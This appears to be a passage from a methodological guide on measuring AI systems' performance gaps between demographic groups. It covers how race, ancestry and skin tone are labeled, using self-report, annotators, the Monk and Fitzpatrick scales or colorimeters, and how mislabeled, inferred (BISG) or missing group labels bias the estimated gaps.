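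**Trained annotators.** Annotators can label photographs of people who can't be contacted, but they record how a person looks to others. Bogen cites health care research in which observed race differed from self-reported race in up to 66% of cases. But perception is sometimes the right thing to measure. Airbnb had an outside partner label the perceived race of some users to see whether hosts accepted guests of different perceived races at different rates, and for this purpose how guests look to hosts matters more than how they identify.

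The ethical objection to annotation is that a stranger decides which group someone belongs to. Sexual orientation, gender identity and some disabilities aren't visible, so an annotator's label for them is a guess. A wrong guess misrepresents the person, and a correct one may expose something they wanted to keep private.

**Software.** Software costs the least per label and always labels the same image the same way, but it can be consistently wrong. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), for example, presents a model that assigns skin tones to faces in everyday photographs. Such a model learns from labeled data, so it can repeat the mistakes in those labels. It also usually has to find the face first, and a detector like the older one at the kiosks would leave people with darker skin unlabeled more often.

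Software can also assign identities to millions of people without asking them. Bogen advises against using new machine learning methods for this unless the people affected clearly agree. (The next section covers the statistical inference of race from names and addresses.) Sometimes an evaluator can avoid labeling individuals by comparing places. A lender could compare its error rates in majority-Black and majority-white zip codes, as long as it reports the result as a difference between neighborhoods and doesn't assign a race to each applicant.

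### Designing the questionnaire

A questionnaire should let people choose several answers, write their own or decline to answer, and its designer should decide in advance how to count each response. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how Sony did this for FHIBE, its image dataset for fairness testing. Sony asked for pronouns and ancestry rather than gender and race. People could answer "prefer not to say" when asked about their pronouns, detailed ancestry, disabilities and pregnancy.

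Sony also asked its annotators about themselves, and divided the count for anyone who gave several answers among the matching groups. For example, an annotator who chose Central Asia, Eastern Asia and the Americas, without naming a subregion of the Americas, counted as one sixth in each of six subregions, because Sony's scheme divides the Americas into four. Annotators who chose both "she" and "he", or neither, counted as half toward each pronoun.

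Fractions are convenient for tracking recruitment, but they assign groups to people who didn't answer. In a performance evaluation, it is better to keep "prefer not to say" as a separate response and report the system's results for those people too. Someone with two ancestries can count fully toward each group's results. A plan for formally comparing those two groups has to state how to handle people who belong to both, because the usual formulas assume the groups don't overlap.

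The form needs testing. Sony's specifications didn't allow people to select "prefer not to say" together with a pronoun, but one supplier's platform couldn't enforce that rule, so the supplier had to contact people to resolve contradictory answers.

Free text lets people describe themselves in words the designer didn't think of, but someone then has to sort the answers into groups. It is good practice to tell people how their answers may be grouped. LinkedIn, for example, tells users that it may put "Korean" under "East Asian" and "Cis Woman" under "Female". Designers should also keep the original answers where privacy allows.

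Categories that work in one country may make no sense in another. U.S. forms have traditionally recorded Hispanic ethnicity separately from race, while France rejects racial categories on principle. People collecting an international dataset can ask every participant a shared question, such as which region their ancestors came from, and add local categories where people use them. But broad regions can't substitute for race, because "Americas" could include both Indigenous people and the descendants of European settlers.

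Members of the groups concerned can help choose the wording. Official definitions of disability, for instance, can be much narrower than how people identify themselves. Microsoft's research found that disabled people were most comfortable sharing data when disability organizations were directly involved in collecting it.

Designers should decide how to merge detailed answers into broader groups before they see the results. Small groups often disappear at this stage. New York City's law on automated hiring tools lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 1,900, which is enough people to measure a 10% selection rate to within 1.3 percentage points. A minimum number of people would be a better rule than a minimum share of the data.

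### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

Recording skin tone instead of race also has a problem, because the most common scale wasn't made to measure skin tone. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the scale to set doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disorders. Type I skin always burns and never tans, and type VI never burns. The original 1975 version had four types, for people with white skin, and types V and VI were added in 1988.

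Doctors determine a patient's Fitzpatrick skin type by asking how their skin reacts to the sun or by examining them in person. Computer vision researchers have usually had people judge it from photographs, as in Gender Shades. Howard and colleagues argue that these ratings aren't Fitzpatrick types, because nobody asked the people in the photographs about sunburn.

The Monk scale has ten skin shades from light to dark, and raters pick the one that matches best. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed it with Google, which released it in 2022. It covers dark skin in more detail than the Fitzpatrick scale, but there is no public account of how Monk and Google chose the ten colors.

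Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, compared both scales with measured skin color. They also tested their own new ten-color scale, based on measurements of 2,517 faces. In the main experiment, 1,747 volunteers rated their own skin, which ranged in lightness from about 30 to 70 on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white).

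| Scale | Change in measured lightness per step |
|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick (6 types) | 14.7 units |
| Monk (10 shades) | 7.4 units |
| New scale (10 shades) | 4.9 units |

Other things being equal, the full range of skin tones in the sample spans fewer than three Fitzpatrick steps. The new scale was the most sensitive and the most accurate in color, but its inventors ran the test, so it needs independent testing.

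Small details of presentation also changed the answers. Volunteers who saw the Monk scale on a white background rated their own skin tone 0.7 steps lighter, on average, than those who saw it on gray. Everyone who rates skin tone for a dataset should therefore see the scale in the same layout.

### Measuring color directly

A single scale from light to dark leaves out hue, although two equally light people can have pinker or yellower skin. The standard CIELAB color system uses three numbers: L\* for lightness, a\* for red against green, and b\* for yellow against blue. Two further measures follow from these:

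hue = arctan( b\* ÷ a\* )

chromaticity = √( a\*² + b\*² )

Chromaticity is the strength of the color. Suppose two people both have an L\* of 60, but one has an a\* of 16 and a b\* of 12, and the other has the reverse. Both have a chromaticity of 20, but their hues are 37° and 53°, so the first person looks pinker. None of the three scales that Cook and colleagues tested was very sensitive to this difference. A dataset for a system that might depend on hue should record L\*, a\* and b\*.

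Many studies use a different summary, the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan( (L\* − 50) ÷ b\* )

With a b\* of 15, an L\* of 60 gives an angle of 34° ("intermediate"), and an L\* of 40 gives −34° ("dark"). The formula ignores redness, and its cutoffs originally came from measurements of people of European ancestry.

A colorimeter supplies these numbers by lighting a small patch of skin and measuring the color. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports three readings at each of 502 places on patients' bodies. Agreement between the readings at each place was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Each reading took a few seconds.

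A device can give consistent skin tone readings that are still wrong. Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices, one costing about $1,500 and the other about $8,500. Each device's repeated readings were close to one another, but the cheaper device gave an ITA that was 36° lower on average. It classified one person who reported having the lightest Fitzpatrick type as dark.

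The difference between the two devices' readings could determine whether a dataset meets a diversity target. Draft U.S. guidance for pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, calls for at least 12.5% of test participants to have an ITA below −50°. The cheaper device put nine of the 52 people (17%) in that range, and the more expensive one put two (4%) there. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues had only one unit of each device, so a fault in one unit could partly explain the difference.

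Results from a larger group were similar. In *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026) assessed 789 people with several scales and instruments, and the shares classified as having light, medium and dark skin depended on the method. A dataset's documentation should name the device used and the place on the body measured, and give the raw color values as well as the categories.

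### How noisy measurements can make race look like the cause

Howard and colleagues tested whether photographs can replace measuring skin color directly with a colorimeter. They studied 345 volunteers, 181 of whom identified as Black and 164 as White, at a biometric test facility in Maryland. Staff measured each person's skin color on both cheekbones. On the same day, nine face-capture systems photographed the volunteers, and an operator took a careful portrait of each one against a gray background. The researchers also had photographs of the same people from the previous one to five years.

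Software calculated the lightness of the face in each picture. Lightness varied by 38 or 39 units on average across pictures of the same person, about three times the average difference between the Black and White volunteers (13 units). The facility's lighting was the same throughout, so lightness could well vary more in photographs from the internet.

The photographs became much more reliable as the researchers controlled how they were taken:

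| Photographs | Correlation with the colorimeter |
|---|---|
| Many cameras, different days | 0.45 |
| Many cameras on one day, adjusted for each camera's average | 0.78 |
| One camera, corrected using the gray background | 0.92 |

The volunteers also reported their own Fitzpatrick type, which explained 48% of the variation in measured skin lightness. Whether they identified as Black or White explained 72%. Within each racial group, Fitzpatrick type was only weakly related to lightness. Howard and colleagues conclude that nobody should use Fitzpatrick type to evaluate computer vision.

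They then tested what poor measurements can do to an analysis. They invented a face recognition score for every volunteer that depended on gender, age and skin lightness, but not on race:

score = 0.8 + 0.01 × gender + 0.01 × age + 0.01 × measured lightness + random noise

Age and lightness are measured in standard deviations from the average. The researchers then acted as if they didn't know the formula. They drew 1,000 random samples from the volunteers and used a standard statistical procedure to choose which factors explained the scores, with race as one of the options.

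| Source of skin lightness | Analyses that included lightness | Analyses that wrongly included race |
|---|---|---|
| Colorimeter | 97.2% | 16.5% |
| Photographs from many cameras and days | 29.2% | 99.6% |

With the photographs, the procedure almost always found an effect of race, although there was none, and usually missed the real effect of skin lightness. This happened because race was a better measure of true lightness than the photographs were. Race accounted for 72% of the variation in true lightness, while the photographs, with a correlation of 0.45, accounted for only about 20% (0.45²).

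The sample made this mistake especially likely, because it had only two racial groups and their skin tones barely overlapped. Race would predict skin tone less well in a more mixed population. The simulation is a good reason to doubt a finding that race matters and skin tone doesn't when the skin tones came from uncontrolled photographs, as in the study of false matches mentioned earlier, though it doesn't prove that any published study got its conclusion wrong.

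### How well human raters agree

People can allow for a dark photograph in a way that simple software can't. In a second experiment by Cook and colleagues, 1,523 people rated photographs of eight faces, with each face photographed by three cameras. One camera made faces 22 units darker than another did, but the average Monk rating shifted by only about a quarter of a step.

The raters introduced a different error by rating White people about two steps lighter on the Monk scale than Black people with the same measured lightness. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all did this. With only eight faces, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the effect means a skin tone rating can partly be a rating of race.

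The most encouraging evidence for the Monk scale comes from Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*. The team included Monk, and most of its members worked at Google. They photographed 19 people in varied lighting and poses, producing 1,515 images. Each image received ratings from five trained annotators in each of Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines.

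Schumann and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the people rated. It was between 0.86 and 0.94 within each country. The median rating was within one step of Monk's own rating for 18 of the 19 people. Agreement was about as high on 86,809 faces from ordinary online photographs.

These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The 19 people covered the whole scale, and it is easier to agree on the order of people with very different skin tones than of people with similar ones. Ratings "within one step" can span three of the ten shades. Ratings also differed between countries. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India tended to rate one person 3 to 5, while those in the United States tended to rate the same person 5 to 7.

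Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three. They based this on the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ ( 1 + (k − 1) × r )

If r is 0.82, the lowest figure for any country on the badly lit images, averaging three ratings gives a reliability of 0.93, and averaging ten gives 0.98. But the formula accounts only for random disagreement. If all the raters see Black people as darker than they are, averaging more ratings will make the result more consistent without correcting that error.

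Raters agree less when the people they rate are more alike. Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021), in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, had three people assign Fitzpatrick types to 1,949 mugshot-style photographs of African American men. All three agreed on only about a third of the images. Showing them example faces didn't help, but correcting the colors against the gray background helped slightly. After both changes, any two raters were within one type of each other at least 89% of the time.

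In an experiment with 165 people, Barrett and colleagues found that raters' agreement on skin tone also depended on the order of the shades and on the type of image, such as whether it showed a face. They reviewed 50 computer vision papers that labeled skin tone, and only nine described the labeling process in detail, analyzed the raters' uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone.

The 2025 study by Weir and colleagues tests how well skin tone ratings from photographs match ratings made in person. They recruited 64 patients at a New York cancer center, with similar numbers in each Fitzpatrick type. Two raters who saw the patients in person agreed well on the Monk scale, with a weighted kappa of 0.75, which counts near misses as partial agreement. One of them later rated the same places on the body from standardized photographs. Agreement with the earlier ratings was 0.61 under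 white light and 0.66 under polarized light, which reduces glare. The white-light ratings were also 0.7 steps too light on average.

Software did far worse on close-up images of the skin. The ITA values it calculated from them had almost no agreement with the colorimeter's, from 0.00 to 0.19 depending on the lighting.

### When photographs are all there is

Many datasets contain only photographs, and researchers can't measure the skin of the people in them or ask them about it. Skin type ratings based on the photographs can still be useful for an exploratory evaluation that compares very light with very dark skin. Bad lighting may move a rating by a type or two, but it is unlikely to make the darkest skin look like the lightest. Comparing neighboring shades is much riskier, and so is using the ratings to decide whether race or skin tone causes a performance gap.

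Splitting the scale in the middle doesn't solve the problem. In the experiment with eight faces, every White person's average Monk rating was below 5 and every Black person's was above 5, even though some of the White and Black people had equally light skin. An evaluator who split the data at 5 would have compared two racial groups and reported the result as a difference by skin tone.

A team in this position should use trained raters from several regions, give them several photographs of each person where possible, and publish every rating as well as the median. The labels should say "perceived skin tone". If the team can still reach even a few dozen of the people photographed, it should measure their skin with a colorimeter and compare the readings with the ratings separately for each racial group. This check can reveal a bias that the raters share, which can't be detected by measuring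 how well they agree.

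## What wrong or missing group labels do to the results

If some people labeled as group A belong to group B, the figure for A partly reflects the system's performance on B. When the labeling mistakes are unrelated to the system's errors, this makes the gap between the groups look smaller than it is, by an amount that is easy to calculate.

Let p be the share of people labeled A who truly belong to A, and q the share of people labeled B who truly belong to B:

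measured rate for A = p × true rate for A + (1 − p) × true rate for B

measured rate for B = q × true rate for B + (1 − q) × true rate for A

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × true gap

Suppose a system makes errors on 15% of group A and 5% of group B, and that p is 70% and q is 98%. The measured error rates are 12.0% and 5.2%, so the measured gap is 6.8 points instead of the true 10. Detecting the gap then takes about 263 people per group instead of 137, by the power formula given earlier.

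Small groups need more accurate labels than large ones. Suppose a data set contains two groups, A and B, and a labeling method is right for 95% of the people in each. If A makes up 10% of the data, the method correctly labels 9.5% of everyone as A and wrongly adds another 4.5% from B. Only 68% of the people labeled A then belong to A, and a true 10-point performance gap between the groups appears as 6.7 points. If A makes up 1% of the data, that share falls to 16% and the gap appears as 1.6 points.

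An evaluator who knows p and q can divide the measured gap by (p + q − 1) to get an unbiased estimate of the true gap. This doesn't restore the precision lost to wrong labels, because the evaluator must also divide the ends of the confidence interval by the same number, which makes the interval about 1.5 times as wide in the first example.

Labeling mistakes of this kind can't create a gap where none exists, unless the same cause produces both a wrong label and a system error.

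### When mistakes share a cause

A badly exposed photograph can mislead the person labeling skin tone and also cause a face recognition system to fail. Suppose a dataset has one photograph each of 1,000 people with darker skin and 1,000 with lighter skin. The system fails on 25% of badly exposed photographs and 5% of the others, regardless of skin tone. Bad exposure affects 300 of the darker-skinned people and 100 of the lighter-skinned people, so the true failure rates are 11% for darker-skinned people and 7% for lighter-skinned people.

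The table shows the effect of mislabeling 100 people. The bad photographs are too dark in the third row and too bright in the fourth.

| People with the wrong label | Failure rate, labeled darker | Failure rate, labeled lighter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.0% | 7.0% | 4.0 points |
| 100 lighter-skinned people at random | 10.6% | 7.0% | 3.6 points |
| 100 lighter-skinned people in dark photographs | 12.3% | 5.0% | 7.3 points |
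| 100 darker-skinned people in bright photographs | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.8 points |

If the raters mislabeled all 300 darker-skinned people in overexposed photographs, the gap would reverse, with failure rates of 5.0% for "darker" and 11.2% for "lighter". The simple correction doesn't help here. In the third row, where p is 91% and q is 100%, dividing by (p + q − 1) raises the gap from 7.3 points to 8.0, twice the true figure.

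Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found a similar distortion in real data, though not from an AI system. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their own race, to the average car insurance premium for each voter's ZIP code, age and gender. They then replaced the reported race with a label inferred from the voter's name and address. The inferred label was correct for about 74% of the voters labeled Black and 86% of those labeled White.

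Black voters' true premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters', but the gap was $3.42 when measured with the inferred labels. Xin and colleagues calculated that mixing the groups would by itself have shrunk the gap to $1.71. The labels and the premiums both depended partly on where people lived. Adjusting for age, gender and neighborhood conditions such as poverty reduced both the true gap and the inferred one, but the inferred one was still about 30% too large. The effect may be weaker elsewhere, because the researchers assigned premiums by ZIP code, which tied them unusually closely to people's addresses.

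### Inferring race from a surname and an address

A label inferred from something else, such as a name, is a proxy label. American lenders generally can't collect the race of car loan or credit card applicants, so regulators have estimated it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case against Ally Bank that led to a $98 million settlement.

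BISG combines two sets of census figures. For each race, the analyst looks up the share of people with a given surname who belong to it, and the share of that race's national population living in the person's neighborhood. Multiplying the two gives a score for each race, and dividing by the total turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a race = its score ÷ sum of the scores for all races

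Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a neighborhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 0.5 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for white. Someone with that surname and address therefore has a 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.3) = 80% probability of being Black.

The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. This assumption can fail when relatives share a name and live near each other, or when racial categories are broad. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the example of Asian Americans named Gupta, who are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. Census figures also go out of date and undercount minorities.

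Even so, the race to which BISG gave the highest probability was correct for 76% to 80% of the North Carolina voters in the study, depending on how precise the address was. But the accuracy of the estimated gap between groups depends on both the accuracy of the labels and how the analyst uses the probabilities.

### Choosing the likeliest group or using the probabilities

One option is to assign each person to their likeliest group and then compare the groups as usual. The other is to count each person toward every group in proportion to the probabilities:

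group's rate = sum of (probability × result) ÷ sum of probabilities

An evaluation can weight each person by their probability of belonging to a group, so someone with an 80% probability of being Black counts as 0.8 of a person in the Black group. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) adapts these weights to measure gaps in AI models' performance.

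*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows when each option gives wrong results. Its example has two neighborhoods. The richer one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, the poorer one has 30 from A and 70 from B, and the analyst knows only where each person lives. The first two rows below come from the paper, and the other rows vary the loan approval rates.

| Approval in richer area (A, B) | Approval in poorer area (A, B) | True gap | Likeliest group | Weights |
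|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |
| 60%, 50% | 60%, 50% | 10 points | 4 points | 2 points |

Assigning each person the most likely group for their area puts everyone in the richer area in group A and everyone in the poorer area in group B, so the evaluation compares areas rather than groups. This overstates the gap between the groups when the areas have very different approval rates. It understates the gap when the areas have similar approval rates but the groups differ within them.

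Weighting people by group probabilities estimated from their addresses gives the correct approval gap if neighbors have the same approval rate regardless of group. It understates the gap if members of the disadvantaged group are approved less often than their neighbors from other groups, and overstates it if they are approved more often. If the estimates also use names, the same conditions apply to people who share both a name and a neighborhood.

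Chen and colleagues tested two ways of using race inferred from address alone, on about 17 million US mortgage applications that also included self-reported race. Assigning each applicant to their most likely group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. Analysts often drop people whose most likely group has a probability below some cutoff, but this increased the overstatement. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% increased it further, and raised the share of people dropped from 6.5% to 63%.

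Both options can also err in the same direction. Among the North Carolina voters, the share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher for Black people than for white people. McCartan and colleagues estimated this gap at 32.5 points when they assigned each voter the likeliest race, and at 24.1 points when they used weights. Black and white neighbors often register with different parties, so an address captures only part of the difference.

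A larger dataset doesn't solve the problem. In simulations in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), both options converged to the wrong value as the number of people in the data grew.

If an algorithm makes the decisions and the race probabilities take account of all its inputs, weighting by those probabilities gives the right gap in approval rates, because applicants with identical inputs get identical decisions. But applicants with identical inputs may differ in whether they would repay the loan, and if that difference is related to race, the estimated gap in error rates will still be biased.

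### Using surnames to separate the groups

McCartan and colleagues propose a method that allows for differences in results between neighbors of different races. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the result among people of the same race in the same place, so each surname supplies an equation for estimating results by race.

Suppose two surnames are equally common in a neighborhood. People with one surname have an 80% probability of being Black and a system error rate of 14%. People with the other have a 20% probability and an error rate of 8%. If everyone else is white:

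0.8 × Black rate + 0.2 × white rate = 14%

0.2 × Black rate + 0.8 × white rate = 8%

The solution is 16% for Black people and 6% for white people, a gap of 10 points. Weighting would give a gap of 3.6 points. Real data has thousands of surnames and some noise, so the researchers fit a statistical model instead of solving the equations exactly. On the North Carolina data, two versions of the model estimated gaps of 47.9 and 48.5 points, much closer to the true gap of 54.6.

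The assumption is reasonable for many outcomes but doubtful for some AI systems. A speech recognizer may make more errors on Vietnamese accents than on Indian ones, and surnames distinguish those speakers even though the census counts both as Asian. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into finer ethnic groups and checking whether the estimate changes. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) instead improves the race predictions before estimating the gap.

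### Checking a smaller sample

Self-reported labels for part of the dataset can replace many of these assumptions. If that part is a large enough random sample, the evaluator can measure the gap within it. With 750 people from each group and accuracy around 90%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about ±3 points.

An evaluator can correct for wrong labels in the full dataset by checking a smaller sample, provided they check failures and successes separately. In the example with dark photographs, the system failed on 135 people labeled darker and 45 labeled lighter. The evaluator could try to get the right label for all 180 failures and for a random sample of the 1,820 successes.

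The check would show that 25 of the 135 failures labeled darker belong to lighter-skinned people, compared with about 75 of the 965 successes. Moving them to the right group restores the true failure rates of 11% for darker-skinned people and 7% for lighter-skinned people. A single value of p for failures and successes together would miss that the labels are wrong more often among the failures. Whoever checks the labels shouldn't know which photographs the system failed on, because knowing could influence their judgment.

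### Reporting a range

Without any correct group labels, an evaluation can often give only a range for the gap between groups. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that proxies for group membership generally can't determine the gap, even with unlimited data, unless they perfectly predict either the group or the results, or the analyst can justify a strong assumption. They instead calculate every gap consistent with the data.

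Consider two neighborhoods of 500 people:

| Neighborhood | Group A | Group B | System failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 25 | 475 | 60 |
| South | 475 | 25 | 30 |

In North, between 35 and 60 of the 60 failures belong to group B, because only 25 people there are from A. In South, B could have between 0 and 25 failures. Group B therefore has between 35 and 85 failures among its 500 members, a rate of 7% to 17%. Group A has the rest, so its rate is 11% if B's is 7%, and 1% if B's is 17%. B's failure rate could be anywhere from 4 points lower than A's to 16 points higher, even though the neighborhoods are 95% segregated.

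Kallus and colleagues applied this approach to 14,903 mortgage applications, using the applicant's county, income or both as proxies for race. The ranges contained the true gaps, but they were wide and all included zero. Narrowing them much would have required better proxies rather than more applications, because sampling error was already small. When the researchers examined an algorithm for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, genetic information predicted race well enough to give much narrower ranges.

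Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, narrow the range with a small set of self-reported labels. They calculate the gap once with weights and once by regression, which estimates how much the failure rate changes as the probability of belonging to B goes from 0 to 1. For the two neighborhoods:

weights: (0.95 × 12% + 0.05 × 6%) − (0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 6%) = 5.4 points

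regression: (12% − 6%) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 6.7 points

The true gap lies between these two estimates if two conditions hold. Among people with the same probability of belonging to B, actual members must fail more often than non-members. Within each group, people with a higher probability of belonging to B must also fail more often. If both relationships are reversed, the true gap still lies between the estimates, but the upper and lower limits swap. If only one is reversed, both estimates are wrong in the same direction and the true gap lies outside them. Evaluators can tell which case applies from the self-reported labels.

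Elzayn and colleagues tested this on models that predicted whether people in six southern states would vote. They used data on 150,000 people per state, with race labels visible for only 1,500 of them. After allowing for sampling error, the ranges always contained the true gap, and they were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from Kallus and colleagues' method. The tests covered false positive rates, true positive rates and the rate of positive predictions. An evaluator who wants a false negative rate has to check the conditions on the true "yes" cases alone, so 1,500 labels may be too few.

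Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. The measured gap of 7.3 points for the dark photographs would disappear if about 40 of the 135 failures labeled darker really belonged to lighter-skinned people and all other labels were right. An evaluator who finds that many mistakes plausible should check the labels before reporting a gap. If labeling mistakes are unrelated to failure, recalculating the gap with several plausible values of p and q is enough.

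### People who decline to answer

Self-reported labels have a different weakness, which is that some people won't give them. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B answer, and within each group, whether people answer is unrelated to whether the system made an error on them. Each group's estimated error rate is then still right on average. But because a smaller share of B answered, B's estimate loses more precision, and an overall error rate computed from the respondents needs reweighting.

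The error rates are wrong if people's experience of the system affects whether they answer. Someone whom a face recognition system has just rejected may be in no mood to fill in a form, or may be especially eager to complain. Within each group:

measured odds of failure = true odds × (response rate after failure ÷ response rate after success)

The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of successes. Suppose the system fails on 10% of the 1,000 people in each group. In group A, 80% answer whatever happened. In group B, 80% answer after a success but only 40% after a failure:

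| | People who answered | Failures among them | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 80 | 10.0% |
| Group B | 760 | 40 | 5.3% |

The system appears to work much better for group B, although it works equally well for both groups. If failure halved the response rate in both groups, each group's measured failure rate would be too low, but the ratio of their odds of failure would be correct.

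The evaluator can often detect this problem by comparing failure rates between people who stated their group and people who didn't, since the system's results are available for both. Here the failure rate is 18% among the 440 people who declined and 8% among those who answered. Similar rates would be reassuring but wouldn't rule the problem out, because opposite effects in two groups can cancel out.

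We can calculate a range here too. Suppose an employer's total workforce figures show that each group has 1,000 people. If all 80 failures among people who declined belong to A, the true failure rate is 16% for A and 4% for B. If they all belong to B, it is 8% for A and 12% for B. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 12 points in B's favor to 4 points in A's, which includes the true gap of zero.

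In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) hid some or all race and sex labels from methods for making census-based models fairer. The audit chose a different method in 37% of comparisons when labels were hidden, and in 54% when it was rerun with complete labels and a different random seed. Tomar used every label to measure the gaps between groups, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a measured gap when people decline to answer.

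Non-response can also undermine a sample meant to correct other labels. If the sample consists of volunteers, the p and q estimated from it describe only volunteers. McCartan and colleagues left out 22% of North Carolina's voter records because race was missing or they couldn't match the record to a second file. This exclusion matters little for comparing statistical methods on the remaining voters, but it would matter for a claim about all the state's voters.

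The best protection is to ask for group labels before people use the system, so that a system failure can't affect their answers. If it is too late for that, the evaluator can try harder to reach a random sample of the people who declined, for instance with a personal call or a higher payment. Some may still refuse, so the evaluator needs to report the results as a range that allows for the labels still missing. Counting everyone who declined as a member of the largest group would mislabel those who belong to other groups.

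## Where to get data when existing datasets fall short

Collecting new data about people is slow and expensive, so a team should first check whether an existing dataset will do. This mostly involves reading the dataset's documentation and counting the people in it.

### Checking an existing dataset

1. Read the license, and find out whether the people in the data agreed to this kind of use.
2. Count the people in each group of interest. For a false negative rate, count only the true "yes" cases. Compare the counts with the number that the power formula requires.
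3. Compare the spread inside each group, for instance by age, region and place of recruitment, with the people the system will serve.
4. Find out who chose the group labels, which options they had, and whether people described themselves.
5. Count the people in each combination of group and condition, and look for empty or nearly empty cells.

The license is worth checking first because it takes minutes to read and can rule a dataset out. Buolamwini and Gebru, for instance, offered the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark only for noncommercial research, so companies couldn't use it to test their own classifiers. Consent is also often missing. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 image datasets used to test fairness. Most came from the web, and only four mentioned consent. Seven had been withdrawn by their makers, though copies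 of withdrawn datasets often remain in newer ones.

FACET and MIAP, two large sets of photographs, have no identifier for each person. An evaluator therefore can't tell how many people supplied the images, and so can't work out the effective sample size.

Data should also be collected in conditions that resemble real use. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a shop that counts its customers with a camera high on a wall. Well-lit photographs of people facing the lens would be of little use for evaluating that system.

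A dataset can pass all five checks and still give misleading results if the developers trained the system on the same images. This is a particular risk with data from the web, so the evaluator should ask the developers whether they did.

Barocas and colleagues conclude that most existing datasets can't support a confirmatory evaluation. These datasets may still be good enough for an exploratory evaluation, and a team can sometimes repair them.

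### Repairing a dataset

Adding labels to an existing dataset is the cheapest option. MIAP, for example, added new labels, including each person's apparent age and gender, to 100,000 photographs from a collection called Open Images. Other researchers added labels for perceived gender and skin tone to COCO, a standard dataset for object recognition.

Adding labels to an existing dataset can't make up for people the dataset doesn't include. Only about 3% of COCO's images and 2% of MIAP's come from Africa, according to estimates that Xiang and colleagues cite. The new labels also record how strangers see the people in the photographs, which has the problems described earlier.

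A team can instead recruit more people from one group. Suppose a dataset has 700 people from group A and 100 from group B, and the system is about 90% accurate for both. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy gap is ±6.3 percentage points. Adding 600 people from B narrows it to ±3.1 points, while adding 600 from A narrows it only to ±6.1.

But the new recordings may differ from the old ones. If the new room is darker and adds four points to the error rate for everyone recorded there, group B's overall error rate rises by about 3.4 points, because six out of every seven people in B were recorded in that room. The evaluation would then show a gap between groups that is caused by the lighting.

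It is safer to recruit 300 people from each group and record all 600 in the new room. The analyst measures the gap separately in the old and new data, then averages the two results, giving more weight to the more precise one. The interval is about ±3.8 points, slightly wider than before, but the difference between the rooms can no longer create an apparent gap between the groups.

### Four sources compared

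When no existing dataset is good enough, a team can scrape public sources, use records from the system's own deployment, or collect data directly from people. The table, based mainly on Barocas and colleagues, compares these options with reusing an existing dataset.

| | Reuse a dataset | Scrape public sources | Use deployment records | Collect from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Least | More than reuse | More than reuse | By far the most |
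| Cost | Low | Varies | Varies | By far the highest |
| Group coverage | Often poor for small or intersectional groups | Good if the source is well chosen | Only people the system has dealt with | As good as the plan and budget allow |
| Group labels | Often missing | Usually added by annotators | Sometimes on file | From the people themselves |
| Condition labels | Usually missing | Usually missing | Sometimes on file | Recorded during collection |
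| Consent | Hard to obtain afterward | Usually missing | Possible to request, but easy to skip | Part of recruitment |
| Suitable evaluation | Mostly exploratory | Mostly exploratory | Exploratory, including gaps that users have already experienced | Exploratory or confirmatory |

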